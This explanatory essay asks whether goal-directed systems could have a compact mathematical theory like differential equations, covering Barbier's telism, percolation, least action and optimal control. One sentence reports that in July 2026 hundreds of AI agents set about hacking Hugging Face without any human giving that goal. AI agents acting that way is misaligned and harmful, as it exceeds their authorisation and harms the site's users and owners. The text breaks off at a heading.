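# Is there a simple mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, comparable to differential equations in physics?

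## What did differential equations do for physics, and what would the same for goals look like?

People explain many things by what those things achieve. A biologist explains a heart by the circulation it maintains, and a chess commentator explains a quiet pawn move by the attack it prepares. A system is goal-directed, or *telic*, if we can explain its behaviour well by an outcome it tends to bring about across varied circumstances. Economics, control engineering, evolutionary biology and computer science each have their own mathematics for the goal-directed systems they study, but nothing in use covers all these systems as compactly as differential equations cover the motion of planets, sound and heat.

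Matthieu Barbier, a theoretical ecologist trained as a physicist, raised the problem in 2022 on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as mrcbarbier. His post, *Do we have the right kind of math for roles, goals*, attributed the lack of a common language to historical accident. A commenter agreed that the mathematics must exist but doubted that its absence was accidental, because the theory seemed complex enough to need breakthroughs in several areas. Barbier replied that researchers might be taking a very long detour, through deep metamathematics, to something "as simple and novel as differential equations".

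### A cup of tea, worked through

A differential equation is a rule that gives the rate of change of a system's state from its present state. Suppose a cup of tea stands at 90 °C in a room at 20 °C. Newton's law of cooling, a decent approximation for a cup on a table, makes the rate of cooling proportional to the gap between tea and room:

dT/dt = −k(T − 20)

Here T is the tea's temperature, t is the time in minutes, and dT/dt is the change in temperature per minute. The constant k depends on the cup, and we take it to be 0.1 per minute.

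At the start the gap is 70 degrees, so the tea loses 7 degrees a minute. If it kept that up for a whole minute it would reach 83 °C. The gap would then be 63 degrees, the loss 6.3 degrees a minute, and the temperature after the second minute 76.7 °C. Anyone can carry on like this for as long as they have patience. The results are slightly wrong, because the cooling slows down within each minute and the arithmetic ignores that. This particular equation also has an exact solution, T = 20 + 70e^(−0.1t), which shows the size of the error:

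| Minutes | One-minute steps (°C) | Exact solution (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| 3 | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| 10 | 44.4 | 45.8 |

Steps of six seconds bring the ten-minute estimate up to 45.6 °C.

The rule is local, connecting each moment only with the next, but together with one starting temperature it determines the whole path. Some systems need more than one starting number. A mass on a spring needs both an initial position and an initial velocity, according to course notes from the University of Miami, and the same step-by-step method then works. In an exercise from Drexel University's *Computing Particle Motion*, students release a unit mass at rest from position 1 on a spring of stiffness 4, then compare their step-by-step curve with the exact answer, cos 2t.

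The same equation also turns up in unrelated subjects. Write G for the gap between tea and room, and the cooling law becomes dG/dt = −kG, which is the law of radioactive decay with G as the number of atoms left. The Feynman Lectures on Physics' *Linear Systems and Review* has a richer example, a mass on a spring next to an electrical circuit:

m d²x/dt² + γm dx/dt + kx = F

L d²q/dt² + R dq/dt + q/C = V

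Position x corresponds to charge q, mass to inductance (a coil's opposition to changes in current), and friction to electrical resistance. Whatever an engineer proves about the spring also holds for the circuit, once the symbols are swapped. The lectures describe how an engineer can use this to predict how a new car will shake on a bad road. The engineer builds a circuit that obeys the same equations as the car, feeds it a voltage shaped like the bumps, and tries out a different shock absorber by turning a dial.

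In these equations, the constants distinguish one spring from another, or a mug from a vacuum flask. Newton's laws of motion don't give the stiffness of a spring, so someone has to measure it, but a new spring doesn't need a new law. This division between a universal form and measured constants is a large part of why a few equations could describe so many different systems.

### Three senses of "simple"

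A theory can be simple because it is short to state, because its equations are easy to solve, or because it needs little prior mathematics. In physics, a theory can be simple in one of these ways and far from simple in another.

In *The Character of Physical Law*, Feynman (1965) gives the law of gravitation as one formula: two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. He adds that a force accelerates a body in inverse proportion to its mass. According to him, everything else about the law follows mathematically from these two statements.

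Working out what the equations imply is harder. Two bodies follow a simple curve, such as Kepler's ellipse. For three, no general closed formula for the motion exists, although, as AMS's *Celestial Mechanics on a Graphing Calculator* explains, the starting positions, masses and velocities still determine it completely. Engineers who send probes across the solar system therefore compute the paths in small steps, as with the tea. Even an ordinary pendulum's equation is awkward to solve once the swings get large. The Feynman Lectures on Physics explains that physicists spend so much time on linear equations, whose solutions can be added together to get new solutions, because those are the ones they can solve. Solutions for goals can't in general be added this way. In chess, for example, combining the best attacking move with the best defensive move does not give the best move.

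A law that fits on one line can still require new mathematics. Newton's law needed calculus, which nobody had a generation earlier. Barbier and the commenter may be closer than they seem, because Barbier asks only for mathematics as new as calculus was in the seventeenth century, which is still a large request.

For the comparison with physics, it matters most that a theory of goals can be stated briefly. It would be unreasonable to expect its problems to be easy to solve, since problems in mechanics often aren't.

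### What counts as goal-directed

In a 20 °C room, the cup of tea ends at 20 °C whether it starts hot or iced. It reaches the same outcome from different starting temperatures, but that outcome depends on the room. If the room cools to 10 °C, the tea ends at 10 °C. A *thermostat* set to 20 °C counteracts this kind of disturbance. When the weather turns cold, it runs the heater for longer and the room stays near 20 °C.

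A thermostat can hold a room's temperature steady against only a few kinds of change. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines wiring its output to an air conditioner instead of the heater. A drop in temperature then switches on the cooling, which makes the room even colder. So goal-directedness comes in degrees, and one way to measure it is by the range of changes under which a system still produces the same outcome.

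Researchers disagree about whether a system as simple as a thermostat should count as goal-directed. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) points out that flames and hurricanes also show stable or recurrent behaviour, so a test based on returning to a preferred state would count far too many things as goal-directed. It adds that a user or designer assigns a thermostat its function, whereas an organism's parts have functions because they help maintain the organism, which in turn maintains them. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) takes a more permissive approach, which it calls "as-if" agency. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as though it had beliefs and goals. On this approach, thermostats deserve study even if the sceptics are right that they lack some ingredient of real agency.

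Defining goal-directedness by how well goals explain a system's behaviour is a version of the as-if approach. Under this definition, a thermostat is weakly goal-directed, and we can leave the question of real agency for later. But goal-directedness then depends partly on who is explaining the behaviour and what they compare the explanation with. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure it objectively.

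The *heart* is a different kind of case because it is a part with a function. In a follow-up post, *What should a telic science look like*, Barbier examines the claim that the heart's function is to pump blood. If the heart is removed, the body fails in a way that has to do with blood not moving. The function therefore lies in what the heart does for the body, and can't be seen in a heart on a laboratory bench. If a mechanical pump replaces the heart, the body carries on for at least some time, so most of what one could learn by dissecting a heart is irrelevant to its function.

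For a *chess player*, human or machine, the goal and the rules are public and exact. Each move may serve several purposes at once, and those purposes serve larger ones, up to checkmate. This makes chess the most clear-cut of the cases, though perhaps misleadingly so.

The *trained AI agent* is the least clear case. Developers produce such a program largely by rewarding good results, and it then carries out long tasks such as writing software. They do not write a goal into it in a form they could later read. Levine notes that an agent trained to maximise a reward often does not act to maximise that reward once in use, especially when conditions differ from those in training. Without defining a goal, researchers can still measure how long a task such an agent completes about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. On one suite of software tasks, that figure rose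 from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026.

### Tests for a theory of goals

One test is generality across fields. The same formalism should apply to the heart and the chess move, with the differences between them confined to something like measured constants. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, shows how far current practice is from this, using a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. A control theorist models each tube of the organism with a differential equation. In simplified notation, with ρ for the density of protoplasm in the tube, it reads

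dρ/dt = α(s − ρ) + exchange with neighbouring tubes

A developmental biologist writes the goal of the whole system as an unspecified function of many local goals and their coordination. A computer scientist estimates how the time to solve a maze grows with its size, and a cognitive scientist may deny that there is any agency to model.

The first term of the control theorist's equation is the cooling law with a target density s in place of the room temperature. Differential equations can therefore include a goal, as a constant that the modeller supplies, but they do not show what makes s a goal when room temperature is not one.

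Hallgren does not see the variety as a defect, because each field has found the compression that suits its own predictions, much as physicists describe a gas either by its molecules or by its pressure and temperature. But the comparison also counts against this view, since physicists can largely derive the pressure and temperature description from the molecular one, while nobody has a similar way to get from one of the four accounts of the slime mould to another.

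Compactness is another test, but it is easy to pass on its own. "Every system maximises something" is very short and rules out nothing, since one can always choose the something afterwards. A compact theory must also make non-obvious predictions. *Agent foundations*, an essay on the field of the same name, which seeks mathematical definitions and theorems about agents in general, restates the usual rule that a theory proves its worth by correctly predicting observations nobody had yet made. Barbier asks that the formalism explain something words alone could not. He thinks most mathematics in the biological and social sciences fails this test because it only confirms a verbal intuition in a toy model built for the purpose.

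Feynman remarked that when Newton first showed that the planets' motions amount to a force towards the sun, weakening with the square of the distance, he had only restated Kepler's findings in another language. Newton added something new when he proposed that every object attracts every other, so that one law explains both the moon's orbit and why people stay in their seats. By this standard, redescribing known behaviour as the pursuit of a goal is still only a restatement, like Newton's first step.

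The remaining test is Barbier's own and the most contestable. It requires that the theory let us describe goals without first describing the parts. We can discuss the heart's role without mentioning muscle, and Barbier wants mathematics that allows the same. This is part of his proposal to explain parts by the constraints that a larger whole puts on them. A theory that began from mechanisms and still covered every case would be a triumph by ordinary scientific standards, so we should not reject a theory for failing this test alone.

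### The jobs it would have to do

The *forward problem* is to work out a system's behaviour from its goal and situation. For the chess player, this means finding the move, given the position and the aim of checkmate. The exact counterpart in mechanics is working out a path from the forces and a starting state.

The *inverse problem* is to infer a system's goal, if it has one, from its behaviour. Newton solved a similar problem in physics when he inferred how gravity weakens with distance from how the planets' periods vary with their distance from the sun. Goals are harder to infer because behaviour also depends on beliefs. A man who walks to a closed café may want coffee and think the café is open, or he may know it is closed and want the walk. Levine notes that without further assumptions nobody can recover both the goal and the beliefs from behaviour alone, even in principle.

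A theory should also settle what must be inside a goal-seeker, a question mechanics never had to answer because a planet can follow its orbit whatever its internal structure. The rewired thermostat fails because nothing in it detects what its switch now does. A system that kept succeeding after such changes would seem to need a world model, a structure from which one can predict the consequences of its actions. Proving such a claim requires a definition of success. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines it with two numbers: a limit on how far the agent's chance of reaching a goal may fall short of the best possible, and the maximum goal depth (roughly the number of sub-goals in a chain) up to which that limit holds.

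A theory of goals would also need to explain where goals come from. The thermostat's goal comes from whoever sets the dial, and the heart's function comes from a long evolutionary history. An AI agent's goal can come from another AI agent. Levine reports that this happened in July 2026, when hundreds of agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and no human had given them that goal. No theory yet predicts which goals a given course of training will produce. A theory that did would explain more about goals than Newton explained about motion, because, as Feynman told his audience, nobody has ever found out why things coast forever.

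## Can goals be explained from the whole down to the parts?

Barbier's own proposal starts from a simple rule that some large system has to satisfy, such as staying alive or winning a game, and works down to what each part must do for the whole to satisfy it. Barbier calls this approach *telism*. A chess commentator uses it when explaining a pawn move by the attack it prepares. Telism does not address where goals come from. The opposite approach, *reductionism*, starts from the parts and the rules they follow and works up to the behaviour of the whole, as when physicists explain a gas by its molecules.

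In a reductionist explanation, small things are simple and large things are complicated. Barbier expects the reverse in telism. The condition on an organism is simple, since it is either alive or dead, but each of its parts has to meet requirements from every level above it. A piece of heart tissue, for example, has to help the heart beat without poisoning the liver. Telism should therefore work best where the nearest source of simplicity lies outside the thing being explained.

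In *a basic lexicon of telic concepts*, Barbier defines a function as the way in which selection on a part derives from selection on the whole. "Selection" here means any rule that allows only some states or makes some more likely than others, and natural selection is one example. On this definition, "the heart's function is to pump blood" means that the organism must stay alive, and therefore the heart must be in a state where it pumps blood.

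The lexicon reserves *purpose* for the same relation in time, where a condition on a long stretch of time (such as being alive next year) puts a condition on the present. It uses *goal* only where the source of the selection and its target partly overlap, as when people set their own aims. Barbier postpones goals in this sense because he thinks progress on functions is easier. So even if telism succeeded completely, it would first give a theory of functions, such as those of hearts and pawn moves, and explaining the goals of a person or an AI agent would take a further step.

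### Why function disappears in isolation

Someone who finds a book in an unknown script can count its characters and work out how many bits of information they could encode. These counts don't give the book's meaning, which depends on a reader. In *Telic intuitions across the sciences* (2022), Barbier imagines a camera wired to a printer that prints the text of *Hamlet* when someone points the camera at the northern night sky. Getting *Hamlet* requires the sky, the machine and a person who recognises the text. The stars alone don't contain the play, and neither does the machine, which prints something else when the camera points elsewhere.

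Barbier turns this into a test. An explanation is not about an object's function if it still works when the object is taken out of its surroundings.

By this test, much of the mathematics of purposeful systems answers other questions. Systems biologists label pieces of a gene network as switches, feedback loops or memories. These labels depend only on how a piece is wired, so they would still apply in an organism where the piece did a different job, or none. Game theorists calculate how agents will act given who they are, what they can do and what they want, but Barbier believes many social scientists would call working out those givens the entire purpose of their field. Optimisation theory does start from constraints on a system, but its users then tend to ask how the parts implement the best solution, or whether the system will ever reach it. Barbier sees the same tendency in ecology, where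 researchers describe the contributions of many species to a large process as "the carbon cycle", which he compares to calling vision the photon cycle.

Barbier's complaint about optimisation seems too strong. Suppose a factory has a fixed supply of steel to divide between several workshops, and each extra tonne benefits a workshop less than the last. At the best division, steel has a single price, which economists call a shadow price, and each workshop should keep taking steel until another tonne would add less than that price. The limit on the whole factory becomes a rule that each workshop can follow without knowing anything about the others. This is the sort of derivation Barbier asks for, and it uses standard textbook mathematics. But it applies narrowly, because the modeller has already decided what the workshops are, every workshop gets the same rule, and the calculation doesn't explain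 why the factory would have a foreman.

### Deletion and substitution

The sciences that study function share two experiments, according to *a basic lexicon of telic concepts*. One is deletion, in which the researcher removes a part and watches how the whole fails. Geneticists knock out a gene and check whether the organism survives, and neuroscientists study which abilities patients lose when they lose part of the brain. The other is substitution, in which the researcher replaces the part with something else and checks whether the whole still works.

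Deleting a part and substituting another for it give different information about the part's function. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition in the Evolving Universe?* (2024) defines the function of a part as the subset of its effects that sustains the whole. For the heart, that subset includes moving blood but not making heart sounds. Removing the heart stops both effects, so it doesn't show which one sustains the patient. Some mechanical pumps push blood in a steady stream with no beat, and if a patient survives with one, the heart sounds weren't necessary.

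Barbier would like to build a mathematics out of these experiments. Removing the heart and removing the intestines both kill, but in different ways, which he calls *failure modes*. The difference is evidence that the two organs have different roles. But removing any one piece of the heart tends to cause the same failure as removing the rest of it. Sorting small parts by failure mode might therefore show where an organ ends, and why the heart counts as an organ while the heart plus a fifth of the lungs does not. Substitution would define a role by the class of things that can fill it, and two roles would be related if their classes overlapped.

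Barbier's largest hope is for a way to measure the distance between roles in systems that have nothing in common. One could then ask whether a word's role in its sentence is closer to that of a gene in its network or of a person in an institution. He has no formula for this distance. He quotes a suggestion from ChatGPT that the subject of a sentence resembles the brain in a body, because both direct the action, and asks what it would mean for such a comparison to be right.

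### Grammar as a theory of roles

Barbier thinks grammar is the only science that has been consistently good at separating what a thing is from what it does. "Cat" is a noun even in a dictionary, but it is a subject only within a sentence such as "Cat bites man". A phrase quite unlike a noun can also be a subject, as "To live forever" is in "To live forever sounds tiring".

Linguists find these roles by deleting or replacing parts of a sentence and asking native speakers whether the result is still grammatical. "The snow melted" and "the victim shouted" look alike, yet English speakers accept "the melted snow" and reject "the shouted victim". One explanation is that "the snow", which names the thing that undergoes the melting, begins as the verb's object and moves into the subject position. In Barbier's terms this method is telism, because speakers judge the sentence as a whole and the linguist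 works down from that judgement to the words.

Some grammatical theories also restrict how roles can fit together, whatever words fill them. According to X-bar theory, every phrase divides into two parts and behaves like one of them. For example, "the ball" behaves like a noun, and "Bill" can replace it.

Barbier is particularly interested in words like "with" and "whom" in "the man with whom I spoke". The phrase doesn't make sense without them, but they carry hardly any of its meaning on their own. He contrasts them with the atoms in a simple magnet. An outside magnetic field acts on the whole magnet, and each atom more or less lines up with the field, so the selection on the whole reaches every part almost unchanged.

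Grammar still falls short of what Barbier wants. Linguists disagree about basic matters, including how to draw the tree of phrases within a sentence. A position in the tree doesn't show what a subject or a tense is, so linguists have to add those labels by hand. The mathematicians who took up grammar mostly studied how small pieces generate sentences, which is a reductionist question. Barbier suspects that language is too complicated to be the first case, and that telism needs a simpler one, closer to a ball falling in a vacuum.

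Chess might serve better, since software can test what would have happened after a different move. Barbier expects broad strategic roles to carry over from chess to Go, but he expects tactical roles to depend on the board and the pieces. He also notes that two opposing goals affect every position, so a defensive move can later become part of an attack. These guesses are plausible, but he reports no test of them.

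### A network of five links

Barbier's simplest example with more than one role comes from percolation, the study of whether randomly placed links on a grid form a connected path from one side to the other. He considers only the grids with a path from bottom to top. These should have more vertical links than expected by chance, but some horizontal links will be essential because they join vertical stretches that don't line up.

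He gives no numbers, but for a small enough network one can count every case by hand. Take two columns of two vertical links each, running from the bottom edge to the top edge, with one horizontal link joining them at mid-height:

```
top     =============
          C |     | D
            +--E--+
          A |     | B
bottom  =============
```

Each link is open with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely configurations. A path can use only open links.

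If E is open, a crossing needs at least one open link below (A or B) and at least one above (C or D). Three of the four arrangements of each pair have at least one open link, so 3 × 3 = 9 configurations allow a crossing. If E is closed, a crossing needs a complete column, either A and C or B and D. Each column is open in four configurations, and both are open in one of these, so 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 configurations allow a crossing. In total, 16 of the 32 configurations allow a crossing.

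Now impose the rule on the whole by keeping only those 16. E is open in 9 of them. A is open in 11, namely 6 of the 9 where E is open and 5 of the 7 where it is closed, and by symmetry the same holds for every vertical link. One can then run the deletion experiment on each crossing, by taking out a link and checking whether a path remains:

| | Vertical link | Horizontal link |
|---|---|---|
| Open, before the rule | 1/2 | 1/2 |
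| Open, given a crossing | 11/16 | 9/16 |
| Deleting it breaks the crossing | 6/16 = 3/8 | 2/16 = 1/8 |

The rule doesn't refer to any particular link, but it affects the vertical links much more than the horizontal one, E. Deleting E matters only when the sole open path is one of the two zigzags, A–E–D or B–E–C, and the other two links are closed. In those two configurations, E is as necessary as any vertical link, just as the word "with" is necessary in its phrase.

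The last two rows of the table contain the same information. A link's deletion figure equals its chance of being open given a crossing minus its chance of being closed given a crossing, which is 11/16 − 5/16 for a vertical link and 9/16 − 7/16 for the horizontal one. This is because opening a closed link never destroys a crossing, so each crossing with the link closed pairs with one that has the link open. The unpaired crossings are the ones that depend on the link. In any network of this kind with even odds, measuring how a rule biases a part gives the same number as deleting the part.

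A link's role can change even if the link itself does not. Suppose C is stuck closed. Five crossings remain, and A and E are each open in three of them. Deleting either one breaks exactly one crossing. Although one is vertical and the other horizontal, A and E now have the same figures because they form a single detour that needs both.

These probabilities also depend on who decides which configurations count as successful. If the links were strips of dry grass and a landowner wanted fire to have no path across, the other 16 configurations would be the successful ones. Each vertical link would then be open with probability 5/16, and the horizontal link with probability 7/16.

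When all five links are open, removing any one of them still leaves a path, so an experimenter who deleted them one at a time would wrongly conclude that none had a function. Of the ten possible pairs, only removing A with B or C with D blocks the crossing. Removing E makes no difference unless two other links are already gone.

Living systems often have this kind of redundancy. Mehta (2024), in *Theory is dead. Long live theory!*, points out that many signalling networks in cells have partly interchangeable components, and that removing one often does no harm. Similarly, researchers can sometimes prune up to 99 per cent of an artificial neural network's parameters after training without much loss in performance. Mehta concludes that function in these networks seems to belong to the network as a whole. This is a difficulty for telism, which tries to find what each part is for.

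Whether parts have separate roles may depend on the task. *Evolutionary path dependence of semantic complexity* (2026) models organisms in which each unit of the body has an ability between 0 and 1 at each function, and a number p controls how the abilities combine. When p is large, one well-adapted unit can perform a function for the whole body, but when p is near 1, the entire body has to adapt. Getting better at one function uses up part of a unit's limited budget, so no unit can be best at everything. In the basic version, the organism is only as fit as its worst-performed function. Deleting units should reveal something like an organ when p is large, but cause only a slight general decline when p is near 1.

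### Does it need new mathematics?

Barbier marks two of his posts as works in progress, and the series contains definitions, examples and questions but no theorem. The percolation example can be solved with ordinary conditional probability, by listing every state of the parts, discarding those that break the rule, and counting the rest. Engineers have long used similar figures to rank the components of a network by how much its reliability depends on each. So the example does not show that existing mathematics is inadequate.

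The calculation also fails Barbier's test of describing functions without first describing the parts, because it starts with five links and their wiring. He knows this, and offers percolation as a "Rosetta stone", a case simple enough to describe in both reductionist and telic terms. In the purely telic version, which he has not written down, the grid would appear only as the distance a path has to cross, a constraint that works against the goal.

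Ordinary probability does seem unable to define the roles. Barbier suggests that percolation has perhaps two of them, advancing towards the top and connecting separate stretches of path. His failure modes don't distinguish these roles, because the failure is always the lack of a path, whichever link one deletes. The figures 3/8 and 1/8 don't distinguish them either, because they measure how much a link matters. A committee member whose vote was decisive for one in eight successful motions would get the same score as the horizontal link, although the two do different jobs. At present, we identify E as connecting and A as advancing by looking at the diagram. A mathematical definition of that difference would be new and useful, but telism doesn't yet have one.

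An earlier attempt by another physicist gives some reason for caution. *The Dawn of Mathematical Biology* (Hoffmann, 2015) describes how Nicolas Rashevsky moved from theoretical physics to biology in the late 1920s and built mathematical models of cell division and nerve conduction. By 1954 he was dissatisfied with his models because they treated blood flow as a problem in hydrodynamics and cell division as a problem in diffusion, but did not show that cells depend on the circulation. He thought mathematical biology was at the stage physics was at before Newton, and he began to look for principles about the organism as a whole.

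Under one of these, the principle of adequate design, a biologist should start from what an organ has to do and work down to its shape and structure, as an engineer would. Rashevsky first required the simplest structure that could do the job, but he found simplicity hard to measure. He then required the structure that made the best use of energy and material, but a design that saves material may waste energy. He finally settled for "adequate", which Hoffmann says is still a bit vague. Rashevsky's student Robert Rosen continued the programme with more abstract mathematics. Yet the most famous result that Hoffmann connects with Rashevsky's school, the McCulloch–Pitts model of neural networks (1943), builds a network up from simple neurons. At least one capable group looked for a common language for function for decades, which counts somewhat against the idea that it is missing only by accident.

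Explaining parts from the whole also requires choosing which whole to start from. This is easy for an organism, because survival is a natural rule to impose, but harder for an ecosystem. Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, ask whether an ecosystem's function is something humans impose on it or a property of the ecosystem itself, and report that ecologists commonly use the word in both senses. If observers are free to choose the whole, they can give almost anything a function, as the landowner did with the dry grass. Philosophers often reject theories of ecological function for being too liberal in this way, although Clark (2025), in *Why the Liberality Criterion Is Dysfunctional for Theories of Ecological Function*, argues that they defer too much to this standard. A telist could reply that functions are always relative to a chosen rule, and that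 the theory applies only once someone has chosen it. This position is coherent, but it leaves out part of what people want to know when they ask what something is for.

Evolution raises a different difficulty because old parts acquire new uses. Scales that regulated body heat in some dinosaurs later became flight feathers. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition in the Evolving Universe?* argues that nobody could have deduced such a use in advance, whereas physics in Newton's style has to start from a list of all possible states. We can list all 32 states of the five-link network, but we have no such list for the biosphere. If the argument is right, it rules out one of Barbier's more distant hopes, a periodic table from which one could compose every functional role. It is less of a problem for a theory of what the parts of an existing organism do, because the organism and its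 parts can already be studied.

### Statistical physics with function as a constraint

Statistical physics, in which Barbier took his doctorate according to Peer Community in Ecology's *BARBIER Matthieu's profile*, is a natural place to look for a mathematics of whole systems. The gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules, and it constrains which states can occur. Barbier suggests similarly modelling a role as a mapping from probabilities imposed on a whole system to the resulting probabilities in one of its parts. The shift from 1/2 to 11/16 in the five-link network is a small example.

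Mehta has called for a statistical physics of living matter that would, among other things, treat function as a constraint. Like Barbier, he doubts that optimisation can be the foundation, because living things probably have too many constraints, of too many kinds, for it to give much insight outside a few well-chosen cases. He proposes borrowing a method from nuclear physics instead. In the 1950s Eugene Wigner could not write down the forces inside a uranium nucleus, so he replaced them with random numbers that obeyed the right symmetry. This gave the correct statistics for the energy levels. Mehta argues that the method works the same way wherever the constraint comes from, so a biological function could enter the calculation just as a conservation law does.

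Models of this kind have matched data well in several fields, and Nemenman and Mehta (2025) review examples in *Randomness with constraints*. Random networks of neurons that excite or inhibit their neighbours reproduce, without tuning, how individual cells in the mouse cortex respond and how their activity is correlated. Random ecosystems with realistic constraints on metabolism reproduce large-scale patterns in soil, ocean and gut microbes. Such models also predicted that a large ecosystem can switch between a steady state and constant fluctuation, and a 2022 laboratory study co-written by Barbier found evidence of the switch. That study is not about telism, which Barbier does not seem to have developed further in print.

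These successes support telism less than they might appear to, because their constraints are mostly facts about wiring, chemistry or energy, such as whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours. Few of them describe a task that the whole system has to perform. Nemenman and Mehta also suggest that interesting biology is likely to lie where a real system differs from the typical random one. If so, these models may leave out most of the specific roles that Barbier wants to explain.

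Proteins come closer to what he has in mind. Barbier points out that one can state a protein's function exactly, such as folding into a shape that binds to a certain other protein, while the genetic code determines which sequences are possible. Statistical models of protein families already turn the requirement that a protein work into probabilities for the building block at each position. But they estimate those probabilities from proteins that have survived evolution, instead of deriving them from a specified task, as was done for the five-link network.

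For most systems, researchers don't know the constraints in advance. Nemenman and Mehta list how to choose them as an open question, along with why random models work so well. *Learning constructive models of emergent systems* (2026) tries to infer the constraints from a population, where evolution has in effect already performed a substitution experiment. Fewer solutions survive under a strong constraint, such as the need for a cell wall, than under a weak one, so the number of coexisting solutions gives a rough measure of the constraint's strength. The paper applies this idea to a simulated population whose 16 features fall into four nested blocks, designed so that the blocks under strong constraints have fewer good solutions. In a real population, however, individuals may share a solution simply because they inherited it from a common ancestor.

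## If the goal is given, is there already an equation for the behaviour?

In telism, someone must choose the rule that the whole must satisfy. Once they have written this goal down exactly, the remaining task is the forward problem of working out the behaviour. Mathematics for this already exists. The oldest part comes from physics, where it long looked like evidence that nature has purposes.

### Least action

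Someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. One way to find its height in between is to work forward from the throw. Gravity reduces the ball's upward velocity by about 10 metres per second every second, so a ball thrown at 10 metres per second stops after one second, 5 metres up, and then falls back.

The other way starts from both ends of the flight. For every imaginable path between the throw and the catch, one calculates a number called the *action*:

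S = ∫ (K − P) dt

K is the ball's kinetic energy, P is its potential energy, and the integral adds up the difference over the whole flight. According to the principle of least action, the ball takes the path with the lowest S.

To try this on a few paths, suppose the ball's height after t seconds is a × t × (2 − t) metres, which peaks at a metres after one second. The action is then (4/3)(a² − 10a). This is −32 for a peak of 4 metres, −33.3 for 5 metres and −32 for 6 metres, so the same 5-metre arc has the lowest action.

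Feynman proves the general case in *A special lecture*. He bends the true path slightly, keeping both ends fixed. If the action changed in proportion to the size of the bend, either this bend or the opposite one would lower the action, and the true path would not have the least action. So a small bend must leave the action unchanged to first order. Feynman writes the first-order change as a sum over the flight, with the quantity −m d²x/dt² − dP/dx multiplied by the size of the bend at each moment. Since the bend could be zero except around one moment, that quantity must be zero at every moment, which is Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration.

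The same argument works for any quantity L that depends on position x and velocity v, and it gives the Euler–Lagrange equation:

d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x

For the ball, L = K − P = ½mv² − 10mx. The left side of the Euler–Lagrange equation is then mass times acceleration and the right side is −10m, so the ball accelerates downwards at 10 metres per second per second. Describing the motion by its endpoints therefore gives the same path as describing it by local forces.

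Feynman also explains informally why a law about a whole path should lead to a law about each instant. If the whole path has the lowest action, every short piece must too, since otherwise changing that piece could lower the total. Over a very short piece, all that matters about the potential energy is its slope, which is the force. Getting a law for each instant from a condition on the whole path is a rigorous case of what Barbier wants, and in his lexicon that condition might count as a purpose.

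### Why the ball has no goal

Pierre-Louis de Maupertuis, who introduced a version of the principle of least action in 1744, took it to show that nature always works by the simplest means. Henri Poincaré was suspicious of this way of talking. *The theory of the double preparation* (2013) quotes his complaint that a molecule under the principle "seems to know the point to which we want to take it".

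The principle of least action is misleadingly named, because the action need not be least. The proof requires only that it be *stationary*, meaning that small changes to the path don't change the action to first order. *When action is not least* (Gray and Taylor, 2007) shows that the action is a minimum on short enough paths, but on long paths it is usually a saddle point, higher than for some nearby paths and lower than for others. The paper compares this to a rubber band stretched over a slippery ball from the north pole. If pulled sideways, a band that ends before the south pole snaps back, but one that runs past it can slide off round the other side. For a mass on a spring, the action is not a minimum over times longer than half an oscillation.

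In *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics*, the philosopher David Glick uses this to argue against the idea that nature aims at efficiency. He says the stationary value could be a maximum. Gray and Taylor rule that out, but a saddle point serves his argument equally well. His argument does not cover every case. For a ball in uniform gravity, the action is a true minimum however long the flight lasts, so we need another reason to deny that the ball has a goal.

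Glick argues that in ordinary explanations by purpose, the end is what the activity is for, but in a least-action calculation the end of the path is one of the premises. Suppose a gust catches the ball at the top of its flight and adds 1 metre per second to its upward velocity. Two seconds after the throw, the ball is a metre above the waiting hand, and nothing in its motion corrects for the gust. Its path after the gust still has the least action, but for a different endpoint. The principle gives the path to whichever endpoint we supply, but a goal-directed system has to reach the same outcome when circumstances vary.

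Glick prefers to treat the principle as a constraint on how systems can evolve, like the conservation of energy. That seems right, but it is awkward for telism, because deriving the part from the whole then isn't enough to make a system goal-directed. Veldman (2023) argues in *Mathematizing Metaphysics* that the purposive reading of least action was abandoned because nobody could model it coherently in mathematics, not because of philosophical objections to purposes in nature.

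### Bellman's equation

Optimal control is the mathematics engineers use to steer machines in a way that minimizes a quantity called the cost. Unlike in mechanics, someone chooses this quantity, and a controller can influence the motion.

In the 1950s the American mathematician Richard Bellman built a theory of such problems on a simple observation. If the best route from Paris to Rome passes through Lyon, then the rest of it must be the best route from Lyon to Rome, since otherwise a better second leg would improve the whole route. This is Bellman's *principle of optimality*, and it closely resembles Feynman's remark about pieces of a path. The controller may still have to accept a higher cost at one moment to minimise the total, as a chess player may give up a piece now for a better position later.

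To turn the principle into an equation, we need five symbols:

- x is the state of the system, a list of numbers such as positions and velocities.
- u is the control, whatever the controller gets to choose at each moment.
- f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes.
- ℓ(x, u) is the cost per unit of time.
- V(x), the *value function*, is the lowest total cost still to come for a system that starts at x.

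Over a short time h, the system pays hℓ and moves to x + hf. By Bellman's principle, V(x) is the smallest possible sum of hℓ and V(x + hf). For small h, V(x + hf) is about V(x) + h∇V·f, where ∇V is the slope of V in each direction. Cancelling V(x) and dividing by h leaves the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation*:

0 = min over u of [ ℓ(x, u) + ∇V(x)·f(x, u) ]

In words, the best control reduces the future cost exactly as fast as it incurs cost now, and any worse control incurs cost faster than it reduces the future cost. If the task has a deadline, V also depends on the time t, and −∂V/∂t replaces the zero. If later costs count for less, at a discount rate ρ, then ρV replaces the zero.

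The converse is a theorem in *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020). If a function solves the version of the equation with a deadline and has the right values at the end, the control it yields is optimal. So someone who guesses a solution can check it without comparing the control with every alternative.

### A goal becomes a differential equation

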